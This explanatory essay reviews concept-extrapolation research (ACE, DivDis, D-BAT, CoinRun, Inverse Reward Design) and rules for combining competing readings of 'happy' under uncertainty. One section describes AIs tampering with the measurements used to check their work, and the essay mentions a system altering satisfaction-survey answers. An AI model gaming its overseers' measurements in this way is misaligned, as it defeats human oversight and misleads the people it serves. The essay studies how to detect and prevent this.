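Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled HappyFaces images and the minimum rate of disagreement between the heads is 10%, divided equally between the two ways of disagreeing. For each image, ACE multiplies the first head's probability of "sad" by the second head's probability of "happy". It selects the 50 images with the highest products and trains the first head to answer "sad" on them and the second to answer "happy". It does the same with the labels swapped for another 50. The remaining 900 images don't affect this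 part of the loss. ACE repeats the selection throughout training, and the minimum usually starts at 0 and rises gradually.

The disagreement is selective because it is limited to the images where the heads already disagree most, and confident because training pushes the heads towards certainty on those images. Two heads with different random starting points will differ slightly on some smiling faces marked SAD, and ACE enlarges that difference. Training towards certainty also moves the boundary between "happy" and "sad" away from where many images cluster. Daniels and colleagues expect this to help because they assume that human concepts have few borderline cases.

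A proof in the ACE paper shows that the correct pair of classifiers can bring the ACE loss to 0, provided that the minimum disagreement rate the engineers set is no higher than the real rate in each direction. The correct pair gets the lowest disagreement loss in DivDis only if the two readings are statistically independent on the unlabelled data, and in D-BAT only if they disagree about every example. The proof doesn't show that ACE will find the correct pair, only that ACE doesn't penalize it, which is also true of ordinary training because it has no disagreement term.

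The experiments covered six datasets in which two features matched perfectly in the labelled examples. One was a simple grid of points, and two joined handwritten digits to pictures of clothes or vehicles. The others were the birds on land and water, photographs of celebrities in which all the women were blond and all the men dark-haired, and pairs of sentences in which every contradiction contained a negation. The experiments did not include HappyFaces. Daniels and colleagues varied the mix rate from 10% to 100% and ran ACE with a minimum of either 10% or 50%.

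With the 10% minimum, ACE beat DivDis and D-BAT at a mix rate of 10%, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With the 50% minimum, ACE beat them at mix rates of 50% and above but did poorly below that. DivDis did best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, as the proofs suggest. So ACE works over a wider range than the earlier methods, but engineers still have to know roughly how often the readings disagree. The researchers also used the true test labels to match heads to features, so these scores measure how well the algorithms find readings, not how well anyone chooses between them.

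Another experiment used the original bird photographs, in which a few labelled birds do appear on the wrong background. The table gives accuracy in per cent when every method had labels only for the type of bird.

| Method | Type of bird | Background | Type of bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
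| ACE, 10% minimum | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, 50% minimum | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

ACE with the 50% minimum was only slightly better than DivDis at recognizing birds, and its lead in the worst group was smaller than the variation in DivDis's result (plus or minus 8.1). It was much better at learning the background, the reading that nobody had labelled. Learning the background matters more for concept extrapolation, because people can only consider a rival reading if the system has learned it well. But with the 10% minimum, ACE learned the background about as poorly as DivDis.

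Daniels and colleagues suggest a way to choose the minimum without knowing the mix rate. Engineers train ACE with many minimums, check the loss on examples kept out of training, and pick the highest minimum that does not make the loss much worse. This method gave a strong indication of the mix rate on the artificial datasets and a moderate one on the realistic ones. However, the researchers used the right answers to decide how much worse was too much, and they call the rule somewhat ad hoc.

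### Detecting tampered measurements

ACE was also tested on a small scale with language models, where the task was to detect when an AI had tampered with the measurements people use to check its work. In the labelled examples, the measurements were always accurate, so "the measurements look good" and "the outcome is good" fitted the labels equally well. In the unlabelled examples, about 10% of the apparently good outcomes were fake. The same problem would arise if an AI rewarded through satisfaction surveys learned to alter people's answers.

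Daniels and colleagues ran the test on two datasets, using language models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranked a real good outcome above a fake one. The best detector, which learned from cases where several measurements contradicted one another, scored 0.985 on one dataset and 0.961 on the other. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the first dataset. On the second, ACE scored lower than the best detector but clearly higher than DivDis and the simpler baselines. ACE used none of the untrusted measurements, so it might still work against an AI that is careful not to leave contradictory ones.

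The researchers knew that the AI in these examples never tampered when the outcome was good, so they trained ACE's heads to disagree only where the measurements were good but the outcome was bad. This also let them identify the head they wanted. Happiness ratings can be wrong in both directions, since someone can click "disappointed" after a conversation that did them good, or "happy" after one that didn't.

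### CoinRun and acting on a reading

A system that pursues happiness has to act, not only sort examples as a classifier does. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested an earlier version of ACE in a video game where a character runs and jumps past monsters and lava to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the reward fitted both "get the coin" and "go right". In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere.

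The standard agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. In one test level it ran past the coin and then jumped against the right-hand wall over and over. The ACE agent had the same kind of initial training, then explored 50 of the new levels without any reward information. The algorithm used what the agent saw there to produce two candidate reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin.

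The researchers then tried two versions of the agent. One maximized the average of the two rewards, a cautious way of acting without choosing between them. For the other, a person compared two images, one that scored highly under each reward, and picked the one with the coin, which provided a single bit of information. This second agent then practised for 100,000 more steps with the chosen reward. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 new levels.

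| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple baseline that keeps moving right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE agent, average of the two rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after one bit of human feedback | 71.70% |

The baseline shows how often an agent gets the coin just because it is on the way. The standard agent beat the baseline by only 3.63 percentage points, which it could have done just by avoiding monsters better. The agent with human feedback beat the baseline by 16.20 points and turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent got stuck, so it seems to have been pursuing the coin.

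The comparison is slightly unfair, because the final agent practised on the new levels and the standard agent didn't. But the extra practice was short compared with the original training, so it is unlikely to explain why the agent turned back. The agent still failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The result also comes from a single game, and the people reporting it have a commercial interest in the method. The CoinRun paper describes ACE as proprietary, and the 2025 paper says a patent is pending and that Aligned AI, Armstrong and Gorman's company, paid for part of the research. The results may still be right, but tests by people with no stake in the company would be more convincing.

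### How much depends on the data and the network

Outsiders have examined DivDis and D-BAT more critically. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that each method works well only on a narrow range of unlabelled data, with accuracy falling by up to 30 percentage points outside that range. ACE was designed partly to avoid this problem, and its adjustable minimum helps.

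The results also depended on the type of network and its pretraining. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points when the second-best network was used instead of the best. No network was best on both of the realistic datasets, and a network's accuracy on a standard image benchmark didn't predict how well it would do on them. On the bird dataset, DivDis with the second-best network had an accuracy of 49.4% in the worst group, compared with the 82.4% Lee and colleagues had reported.

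Benoit and colleagues showed that engineers cannot choose the network and the unlabelled data separately, because which network performs better can depend on the unlabelled data. They trained two types of network with D-BAT, using the same labelled data and two different sets of unlabelled images. With the first set, a simple network scored 89.2% and a network designed for images scored 56.7%. With the second set, the simple network scored 55.4% and the network designed for images scored 77.0%.

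Adding heads is a possible remedy, especially for happiness, which has more than two readings. In a toy problem, Lee and colleagues found that 20 heads together covered the whole range of simple rules consistent with the labels. But when Benoit and colleagues increased the number of heads from two to five on the bird photographs, DivDis's score fell from 49.4% to 48.4%, and D-BAT's stayed at 57.1%.

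Benoit and colleagues also proved that disagreement alone cannot guarantee a good reading. Suppose the correct label for four new photographs is "happy". Six classifiers could each mark a different pair of the photographs happy, and a seventh could mark none happy. These classifiers are very diverse, since any two agree on at most two photographs. Yet none labels more than two of the four correctly, which is no better than guessing. Benoit and colleagues prove that such a set also exists for larger collections, with almost twice as many classifiers as new examples.

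The algorithms do better than this in practice because neural networks tend to learn some features rather than others, and on these benchmarks those are often the features people have in mind. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for ACE, whose heads may learn to disagree about something irrelevant as long as they fit the labels. They used the same type of network in all their realistic image experiments, so they did not test how much ACE depends on that choice.

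### Four neat clusters

A commenter on the HappyFaces announcement objected that the benchmark had little to do with unfamiliar situations and looked more like *clustering*, in which a program sorts unlabelled examples into groups of similar ones. One could divide the images into four clusters, then find the two that match the labelled examples. The other two would be the smiling faces marked SAD and the unsmiling faces marked HAPPY. One classifier would call the first of these happy and the second sad, and the other would do the reverse. The commenter didn't expect such a crude method to win, but thought a more specialized clustering algorithm might.

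I think the objection is largely right about the benchmark.

HappyFaces has four separate clusters because its designers combined two features that each have two values. ACE relies on similar gaps between clusters when it moves its boundaries to where there are few examples. Ordinary lives vary by degrees in pleasure, health, success and companionship, so there may be no gap between lives that are happy under one reading and lives that aren't.

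Even with four perfect clusters, more than two readings fit the labels. "Happy" could apply only to images with both a smile and the word HAPPY, or to any image with at least one of them. The police AI example has the same ambiguity, since it was unclear whether the AI had to satisfy both of its goals. For welfare, the reading that requires both features is plausible, since many people would say that a happy person both feels good and has a life that is going well. If an algorithm finds only the two separate features, people must still decide how to combine them. Daniels and colleagues allow for this, and hope the separate concepts will be useful building blocks for the one people want.

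### From words and smiles to pleasure and a good life

For anyone interested in emotions, the better of the two readings in HappyFaces is still only "this face is smiling". It would include an actor's smile but miss a contented person who can't move their face muscles. Both readings concern things visible in the image, so the benchmark doesn't test Armstrong's belief that a system could extrapolate from videos of happy people to the people themselves.

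Felt pleasure and life evaluation are harder to separate because a short clip may show neither. A video of Synofzik's patient at 4 volts would not show what he thought of his life. Making the heads disagree can't recover information that the examples don't contain. Engineers would need diaries, interviews and records that follow people for years, including people whose felt pleasure and life evaluation had diverged.

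People who feel wonderful but think their lives are going badly are rare in ordinary data. Suppose they appear in 1 in 1,000 unlabelled records, while people who smile out of politeness appear in 1 in 10. An algorithm that requires its heads to disagree on at least 10% of the records would probably separate smiles from feelings and leave pleasure and life evaluation combined. If engineers lowered the minimum to 0.1%, the heads could still meet it by disagreeing about polite smiles. Engineers could add more records of the rare kind, but only if they already knew which readings they were looking for.

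No one has lived through years of artificial euphoria without side effects, so there are no records of such a life to add to the data. A powerful system might be the first to make it possible, and it would have to recognize that "happy" had more than one meaning before it did so. Aligned AI's ultimate aim is a similar ability. It wants an algorithm that could separate the meanings after seeing a single conflicting image, or even after only predicting one. By contrast, the HappyFaces result at a mix rate of 10% used a set of unlabelled images in which one in ten already showed the conflict.

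## Measuring conflict between meanings and choosing cautiously

A system that has found several meanings of "happy" must still choose one action. Often this causes no trouble. If the same action is best whether clicks or smiles count as happiness, the system can take it without knowing which the engineers meant. Armstrong proposed a number that measures how far a system is from this case. When the number passes some threshold, he wants the system to act more cautiously or ask people for more information. But caution is hard to define, and several sensible rules for it would lead to quite different lives for the same person.

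### How much weight each reading gets

Armstrong first gives each candidate reward function r a weight, which he calls its goodness of fit:

f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r))

Here R is the reward in the labelled examples, d(r, R) is the distance between r's scores and those rewards, and c(r) is the complexity of r. The function exp(−x) equals 1 when x is 0 and falls quickly as x grows, so a reading gets a high weight if it matches the labels well and is simple to express.

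The numbers in this example are invented. Clicks match the training rewards perfectly, so their distance is 0. If counting clicks has a complexity of 1, its weight is exp(−1), or about 0.37. Smiles match almost perfectly, so with a distance of 0.1 and the same complexity, their weight is exp(−1.1), or about 0.33. The reading "clicks count until the blockchain reaches a certain length" also matches perfectly, but if its complexity is 8, its weight is only about 0.0003.

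Under this formula, a reading that fits slightly worse loses a little weight instead of dropping out. But Armstrong doesn't specify the units of distance or complexity, which affect the weights. If the engineers made every error count ten times as much, the smile's distance would be 1, and its share of the weight it splits with clicks would fall from nearly half to about 27%.

### What readings lose by sharing one world

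For each reading, m(r) is the highest expected score the system could reach under r if it did nothing but maximize r. Armstrong's measure of splintering is:

Σ f(r) m(r) − m( Σ f(r) r )

The first term is the weighted sum of the best scores the system could get if it maximized each reading in a separate world. The second term is the highest weighted sum it can get with a single policy, or way of acting, for all the readings. The difference is how much of the total score is lost because there is only one world.

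This difference is never negative. Let π be the policy that maximizes the weighted sum, and let V(r, π) be its expected score under r. The second term is then Σ f(r) V(r, π). By definition, m(r) is the highest expected score any policy can get under r, so V(r, π) is at most m(r) for every reading. The weights are all positive, so the second term can't be bigger than the first. The two are equal only when π is the best possible policy under every reading.

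In an invented example, a system can give someone one of four lives. In A, it stimulates the person's brain and persuades them that their life is going wonderfully. In B, it helps them take on demanding projects. C is a balanced life, and D is the ordinary life they have now. The system has found three readings of "happy" and scores each life under all of them.

| Option | Felt pleasure | Life evaluation | List of goods |
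|---|---|---|---|
| A: stimulation with persuasion | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| B: demanding projects | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| C: balance | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D: ordinary life | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose each of the three readings has a weight of 1/3. If the system can provide only C and D, C is best under every reading, so both terms equal 6 and the measure is 0. If it can provide all four lives, the best scores under the three readings are 10, 10 and 9, which average 9.67. A has the highest weighted average, 7.33, so the measure is 2.33.

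The two cases have the same readings and weights and differ only in the system's abilities, so a label can work well in a weak system and fail in a stronger one. But more power doesn't always increase the conflict, because if the system discovered a life that scored 10 under every reading, the measure would drop back to 0.

The system can calculate the measure before it acts, so nobody has to live through A to discover the conflict. However, the calculation needs accurate predictions about lives that nobody has lived, and it includes only the readings that the system has found. If the system had missed the list of goods, A would be best under both remaining readings, the measure would be 0, and the system would go ahead with the stimulation without warning.

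### Four rules for the same choice

When the measured conflict is high, the system needs a rule for choosing between options. It could choose the option with the highest average score. It could instead add up the logarithms of each option's scores, which ranks the options the same way as multiplying the scores. Or it could use the worst-case rule, which picks the option whose lowest score is highest.

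| Option | Average | Sum of logarithms | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stimulation with persuasion | **7.33** | 5.30 | 2 |
| B: demanding projects | 7.00 | **5.66** | 4 |
| C: balance | 6.00 | 5.38 | **6** |
| D: ordinary life | 5.00 | 4.83 | 5 |

Stimulation has the highest average because its two excellent scores make up for a terrible one. Taking logarithms puts B first because it gives low scores more weight, so that an increase from 2 to 4 counts as much as one from 4 to 8. C ranks first under the worst-case rule, which depends only on each option's lowest score, so C would still rank first if B's two higher scores were a thousand each.

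The Pareto rule rejects an option only if another is at least as good under every reading and better under at least one. Here it rejects D, because C beats D under all three readings. It doesn't rank A, B and C against each other. This is the least controversial of the four rules, but it permits the stimulation. In a large set of options, it would permit any life that is best under even one reading.

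A's lead on the average is also fragile. If the weight of the list of goods rose from 33% to 37%, with the other two readings sharing the rest equally, B would lead instead. The weights come from Armstrong's formula for fit, so measuring complexity slightly differently could cause a change that small.

### Units and zero points

Suppose the engineers score the list of goods out of 100 instead of 10, multiplying every score in the last column by ten. The lives and the order in which the list ranks them haven't changed. But A's scores are now 10, 10 and 20, so its lowest is 10, and the worst-case rule switches from the balanced life to the stimulation. The average also switches, from A to B. The logarithmic ranking stays the same, because multiplying a score by ten adds the same amount to its logarithm for every option.

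The zero point can also matter. Suppose the engineers return to the original scale but set the list's zero at the worst imaginable life instead of a life with none of the goods, which adds 10 to every score in that column. A still has the highest average, since all the averages rise equally. But the choice under the logarithmic rule changes to A, because A's product becomes 1,200 and B's only 608.

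| Rule | Original scores | List score multiplied by 10 | List score raised by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | A | B | A |
| Sum of logarithms | B | B | A |
| Worst-case rule | C | A | A |
| Pareto rule | Rejects only D | Rejects only D | Rejects only D |

So the average needs a common unit, the logarithmic rule needs a zero point for each reading, and the worst-case rule needs both. Armstrong's measure, like the average, depends on the units. It would rise from 2.33 to 23.3 if the engineers multiplied every score by ten, so a threshold for it is meaningless until they fix the units.

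*intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, a post on LessWrong, explains the problem for a single agent that is unsure of its own utility function, its rule for scoring outcomes. This case is simpler than an agreement between several people, since the agent cannot threaten or cheat itself. But multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, so those preferences don't determine how to compare a point of one function with a point of another.

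One solution is to rescale the readings so that they all vary by the same amount. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends equalizing variance, a measure of how widely scores are spread, as the most plausible way to give every theory an equal say. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* describes another method, which compares the best policy for each utility function with a random policy. Its author came to see that "random policy" isn't well defined, because someone who picks careers at random will have a very different life from someone who moves their muscles at random.

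Equalizing the spread makes the choice of units irrelevant, but the result then depends on which options are compared. If we rescale the four lives in this way, A still has the highest average. Now add a fifth life, of constant pain, which scores −40 for felt pleasure, −40 for life evaluation and 2 for the list of goods. The Pareto rule rejects this life, but its low scores widen the spread on the first two measures so much that rescaling shrinks the differences between A and B on them to almost nothing. The difference on the list of goods then outweighs them, and B has the highest average. This happens whether the engineers equalize the variance or the range from worst to best.

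Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, discuss this problem for people unsure which moral theory is true. They point out that one could equalize the spread only among the options that survive the Pareto rule. That would remove the life of constant pain from the calculation and restore A.

Readings of "happy" are easier to put on a common scale than moral theories because they all have to fit the same labels. Each reading gives roughly 1 to the happy people in the training clips and 0 to the unhappy ones, which fixes a unit and a zero for lives like those in the clips. The labels don't determine how the scale continues for other lives. One reading could give an extraordinarily good life a score of 1.2 and another could give it 12, although both fit the clips perfectly. The system therefore still lacks common units in the unfamiliar cases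 for which it needs a cautious rule.

### The worst case in Inverse Reward Design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied the worst-case rule to a robot. They argue that a robot should treat the reward its designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as a definition of it. A designer tests a reward in training environments and keeps it if the resulting behaviour looks good. The robot should therefore consider any other reward under which the same behaviour would have scored well in those environments.

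In their experiments, a simulated robot crosses a grid to reach a target. The designer prefers short routes and dirt paths to grass, and never thinks about lava because there is none on the training map. Rewards that punish lava and rewards that favour it all lead to the same behaviour on that map, so the robot cannot rule any of them out. It draws a sample of possible rewards according to their probability, then chooses a path as follows:

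chosen path = argmax over paths ξ of [ min over sampled weights w of w · φ(ξ) ]

Here φ(ξ) lists the features of a path, such as how much grass it crosses, and w gives each feature a weight. For each path, the robot finds the lowest score under any of the sampled rewards, then takes the path whose lowest score is highest. On a test map where 5% of the squares were lava, a robot that took the designer's reward literally could drive through the lava, while the cautious robot went round it.

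In another test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, but on the test map, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. Training hadn't shown which sensor the designer meant to rely on, so the robot headed for a target that both sensors recognized. A happiness system that did the same would look for people who both smile and click "happy".

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not maximize the average of the possible rewards because a robot that does so behaves exactly as if it were certain that the average was the true reward. Identifying what the robot is unsure about then does not make it more cautious. In CoinRun, the agent that maximized the average of two rewards collected more coins than the standard agent, but both of its rewards were harmless.

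In harder tests, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava well when the designer's reward used those numbers directly. It did worse when a classifier had already sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find a reward, based on the raw numbers, that would produce the behaviour planned from the classifier's output, and estimate how uncertain that reward was. This is discouraging for happiness, because engineers who turn a happiness classifier into a reward are using the less successful arrangement.

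### Whole paths, single steps and reference points

A worst-case rule can apply to a whole path or to each step separately. Suppose someone has a week of intense pleasure with nothing else to recommend it, then a week of joyless but worthwhile work. The two weeks score 10 and 0 on felt pleasure, and 0 and 10 on the list of goods. The fortnight totals 10 under each reading, but if the system takes the lower score each week, it gets 0 both times. A bland fortnight that scores 4 a week under both readings totals 8, whichever way the rule is applied. The varied fortnight therefore ranks higher when the rule applies to the whole path, and the bland one ranks higher when it applies to each week.

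Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that taking the minimum at each step was substantially more robust. They think this is because the robot works with a limited sample of rewards. Taking the minimum at each step works if one sampled reward punishes lava and another punishes a different danger, whereas judging a whole path at once requires a single sampled reward that is pessimistic about every kind of square. Taking the minimum at each step would also give people blander lives.

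They also ran into the zero-point problem and concluded, "Rewards need a reference point." If a robot sets all the features of one action to 0, every possible reward gives that action a score of 0. Any other action then has a worst-case score below 0 unless it is better under every reward, so the robot will nearly always choose that first action, even though the choice of zero was arbitrary.

This is a serious problem for the four lives, because A, B and C each win when we use them as the reference point. If we subtract B's scores from everyone's, B has 0 under all three readings, and A, C and D each have a negative score under at least one reading, so the worst-case rule picks B. Likewise, it picks A if we subtract A's scores and C if we subtract C's. D doesn't win when we subtract its scores, because C beats it under every reading.

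The choice of reference point therefore needs justifying. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three: the state in which the robot starts, the average features of its behaviour in training, and an adjustment for how much reward is available over all possible paths. The training average worked best. They say this was probably because the test maps were so similar to the training map. For happiness, the person's present life seems a natural reference point. Using it leads to choosing C in the example, because a change then has to be an improvement under every reading.

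This may make a system much too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava. A system that compared everything with ordinary life would refuse B, because demanding projects reduce felt pleasure by one point, even though they raise the other two scores by 3 and 4. If felt pleasure on the day was one of its readings, it would also refuse a slightly unpleasant medical treatment that added years to someone's life.

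*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim of such planning as choosing actions whose reward has low variance across the possible reward functions. Low variance can't be the whole aim, because C and D both have zero variance in the example, and so would a miserable life that scored 1 under every reading.

### Smooth minimums

*Smooth minimums* are rules between the average and the worst case that give extra weight to low scores without ignoring high ones. Armstrong suggests them as a first, deliberately overcautious method. As the system learns how easily human values break, it should develop a more suitable kind of caution. He adds that it may also need extra caution at the end, since a model of how cautious people are would probably underestimate how cautious the system needs to be.

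He explains the appeal of a smooth minimum with examples from his own life. He values reducing both poverty and the risk of human extinction, and he would be content to maximize a weighted sum of the two, even if all his effort went to one. He also values being generous and reading interesting books, but he would rather maximize a smooth minimum of these, because maximizing a sum could mean that he never read again or was never generous again. Happiness looks more like the second pair, since few people would accept a life with no pleasure just because it contained many other goods.

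Armstrong's formula is a weighted average in which a score u gets a weight proportional to exp(−u), so the lowest score usually dominates. If the three readings start with equal weight, A gets 2.01 in the example, B gets 4.10, C gets 6 and D gets 5, so C wins, as it does under the strict worst-case rule. But if the engineers write all the scores out of 1 instead of 10, so that B's become 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, the weights are much more even and B wins. None of the other rules changes its choice when all the scores are divided by the same number.

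More oddly, the formula can also give a worse life a higher score, even though it is a plausible way to be cautious. A life that scores 6, 6 and 7 gets 6.16, but a life that scores 6, 6 and 10 gets only 6.04. The second life is at least as good under every reading, so the first would be rejected under the Pareto rule. The formula ranks the first higher because raising a score also lowers its weight, which can outweigh the gain. Other smooth minimums, such as the negative logarithm of the sum of the exp(−u) terms, avoid this.

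The commenter who thought that features apply by degrees suggested a simpler method, giving bad features more weight than good ones. If bad features count double, a situation that is an 84% match for something desirable and a 52% match for something undesirable scores 84 − 104 = −20, so the system avoids it. This method requires the system to identify which features are bad, but the readings differ on which ones are.

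### Logarithms as a bargain

The logarithmic rule comes from a theory of bargaining as well as from a preference for caution. Imagine that each reading has a representative who argues for it, and that all the representatives must agree on one action. If they fail, they get some fallback outcome, which economists call the *disagreement point*. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the option with the greatest product of gains over that point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version that takes account of how probable each theory is:

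maximize Π (uᵢ − dᵢ)^pᵢ, or equivalently Σ pᵢ log(uᵢ − dᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the score under theory i, dᵢ is the disagreement point's score under that theory, and pᵢ is the theory's probability. When every dᵢ is 0 and the probabilities are equal, this is the rule used to choose B.

Nash showed that only his solution satisfies four conditions. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) find these conditions plausible for moral theories too. First, changing the scale of anyone's scores must not change the result. Second, no available option may be better than the chosen one for one bargainer and at least as good for everyone else. Third, bargainers in identical positions must get identical results. Finally, removing a losing option must not change which option wins. Maximising the product also favours equal gains, because 4 and 4 multiply to 16, while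 2 and 6 multiply to only 12.

As Kaczmarek and colleagues point out, this prevents a theory from dominating just because it assigns enormous stakes. A religion on which saving a soul is astronomically better than saving a life can dominate an average even if it is very improbable, but multiplying all its scores by a billion doesn't change a Nash bargain. Similarly, a far-fetched reading of happiness couldn't dominate a system's choices by giving huge scores to copies of the program that prints "I am happy". The drawback is that real stakes have no effect either. Suppose the system bargained afresh each day, and one reading correctly implied that an action would be a thousand times worse than anything else the system did that day. The sum of logarithms wouldn't reflect how much worse the action was than those of the day before.

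Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat this dependence on how one divides up decisions as a serious problem. In their example, Jenny can kill one person or let two die, and can also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal probability to two moral theories, one on which the donation matters far more and should go to extinction risk, and another on which killing matters far more and she must let the two die. If she bargains over each decision separately, she should toss a coin for both. If she bargains over them together, she should let the two die and give the money to extinction risk, following each theory on the choice that matters more under it. A system that makes thousands of small decisions about one person's life would need a rule for whether to bargain over each day or over the whole life.

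The disagreement point is also hard to choose, because there is no real negotiation and so nothing would actually happen if it failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider doing nothing, a lottery in which each theory gets its favourite option with a chance equal to its probability, and an imaginary outcome that combines the worst available score under each theory. If we use the imaginary outcome, the zero points in the four-life example are 4 for felt pleasure, 5 for life evaluation and 2 for the list of goods. C's gains over these points multiply to 2 × 1 × 4 = 8. Every other life is the worst under some reading, so its product is 0, and C wins.

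But the lowest life evaluation, 5, came from D. If somebody removes D, which nobody would have chosen, the lowest becomes C's 6. C's product then becomes 0 as well, and the rule can't rank the three remaining lives unless the system may choose lotteries between them. Nash's condition about losing options guarantees the same bargain only when the disagreement point doesn't change.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one way of maximizing an average. Kaczmarek and colleagues are more favourable to bargaining. They give each theory a share of a person's resources in proportion to its probability. The disagreement point is the outcome in which each share is spent as its theory recommends. On their approach, someone unsure whether to fund deworming tablets abroad or soup kitchens at home should split the money, unless another arrangement is better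 according to every theory.

### Happy people and videos of happy people

Armstrong's formula for a cautious mix of "make people happy" (R₁) and "make videos of happy people" (R₂) is log(R₁) + log(R₂). He expects a system that maximizes it to produce plenty of both.

To test this, suppose the system spends a share x of one budget on people and the remaining 1 − x on videos, and each reward is proportional to the money spent on it. Apart from constants, the system maximizes log(x) + log(1 − x). At the maximum, moving a little money from videos to people raises the first term as much as it lowers the second, so 1/x = 1/(1 − x), and x is one half. The cost of a video doesn't affect the split, because it only adds a constant.

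The other rules either do far worse or depend on arbitrary units. Suppose making one person happy costs as much as making 1,000 videos, and each happy person or video scores one point. A system that maximized the average would make only videos. The worst-case rule would spend 99.9% of the budget on people, because the remaining 0.1% buys an equal number of videos. But if it took a million videos to score one point, the same rule would spend 99.9% on videos. The logarithmic rule spends half the budget on people in every case.

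Armstrong's claim holds up for two readings, because half of a very large budget could still pay for a lot of happiness. It gets weaker with every spurious reading the system adds. If "happy" could also mean paintings of happy people, and these need their own money, people get a third of the budget. With nine spurious readings they get a tenth, and with 99 they get 1%. People's share also falls if the system counts two descriptions of the same mistake as separate readings. For example, one colour video satisfies both "videos of happy people" and "colour videos of happy people", so the system maximizes log(x) + 2 log(1 − x) and people get a third instead of a half.

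Weighting the logarithms by probability solves the problem of copies. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that two copies of a moral theory that split its probability have the same combined influence as the original. With these weights, the share for people equals the probability of the reading "make people happy". But Armstrong acknowledges on AXRP that the videos fit the training data best, so under his formula for fit, people might get less than half even with only two readings.

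A proportional split is also less appealing here than in moral philosophy, where someone who divides money between deworming and soup kitchens thinks either might be the better cause. In this case, people already know that videos aren't happiness, and the system spends half its budget on them only because it hasn't learned this.

The system can use logarithms in two ways. If it takes logarithms of the rewards it actually gets and maximizes their expected sum, it will never risk leaving either reward at 0, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take logarithms of expected scores. That makes a guaranteed even split of the budget exactly as good as a fair coin toss that spends it all on happy people if heads and all on videos if tails. They doubt that people who like splitting their donations would be just as happy to toss a coin, and for the future of humanity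 the difference between the two options would be enormous.

A better compromise is possible if one thing can satisfy both readings. Filming people who are actually happy takes few resources beyond those needed to make them happy, so representatives of both readings might prefer it to separate spending. On AXRP, Armstrong similarly says that the goal of a system that values paperclips is easy to combine with human flourishing, because there can be more of both. However, an efficient maker of videos wouldn't need real people. On a logarithmic scale, more videos also always add value, and going from a billion to two billion is worth as much as doubling the number of happy people.

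The people's half of the budget could also be misspent. The label "make people happy" itself has several readings, and brain stimulation probably takes fewer resources than helping people with demanding projects, so a system could give half of everything to people and still spend it on A.

### Readings with opposite signs

All these compromises need options that do reasonably well under every reading. In Filan's bank-balance example, one reading rewards a high balance and another rewards a low one once the blockchain reaches a certain length. After that point, no option does reasonably well under both, because whatever is good under one reading is equally bad under the other.

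Suppose one reading of happiness gives three possible lives scores of 10, 0 and −10, and a second reading reverses the signs. With equal weights, every life averages 0, which was Filan's objection to averaging. The worst-case rule picks the life that scores 0. Logarithms don't work, because every life has at least one score that isn't positive. The Pareto rule rules out none of the lives. Armstrong's measure detects the conflict. The best score is 10 under each reading but 0 under the equal mix, so the measure is 10.

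Weighting the readings affects the average but not the worst-case rule. If the reversed reading has a weight of 10%, a life that scores 10 on the other reading and −10 on the reversed one has an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so the system chooses it. The worst-case rule ignores the weights and still picks the life in the middle. One absurd reading can therefore block every improvement, however improbable it is.

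Total opposition is unlikely in readings of "happy", but they could easily oppose each other on particular points. One reading might count grief at a funeral as a loss, for example, and another might count it as part of loving somebody. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a bargain that could help in such cases. Jane is equally unsure between a theory on which it is good to create more people and one on which it is bad. If she splits her savings between a fertility programme and a contraception programme, the two cancel out. Both theories agree, however, that giving people bed nets against malaria does some good. If f, c and m are the shares of her money for fertility, contraception and malaria, the scores are:

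- first theory: 10f − 10c + 3m
- second theory: −10f + 10c + 3m

Splitting the money between fertility and contraception scores 0 under both theories. Spending everything on bed nets scores 3 under both, and the product of 9 is the highest available, so the Nash bargain selects bed nets. Bed nets also have the highest average score. Multiplying the second theory's scores by ten would give contraception the highest average, but bed nets would still have the highest product. Similarly, a happiness system could leave mourners to grieve and help with something that is good under both readings, such as bringing relatives to the funeral.

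A third option doesn't help when two utility functions are opposed on everything that matters. Armstrong gives the example of one that values extreme suffering, which he says is very difficult to combine with one that values human happiness. He tells Filan that conservative combination won't always work and is "more a placeholder than a full method", offered as an example that others can build on. He defends it by arguing that most extrapolation involves trade-offs between different goods rather than reversals. He says that nobody knows the exact balance between liberty and freedom from pain, but that a vast range of balances would produce very good worlds.

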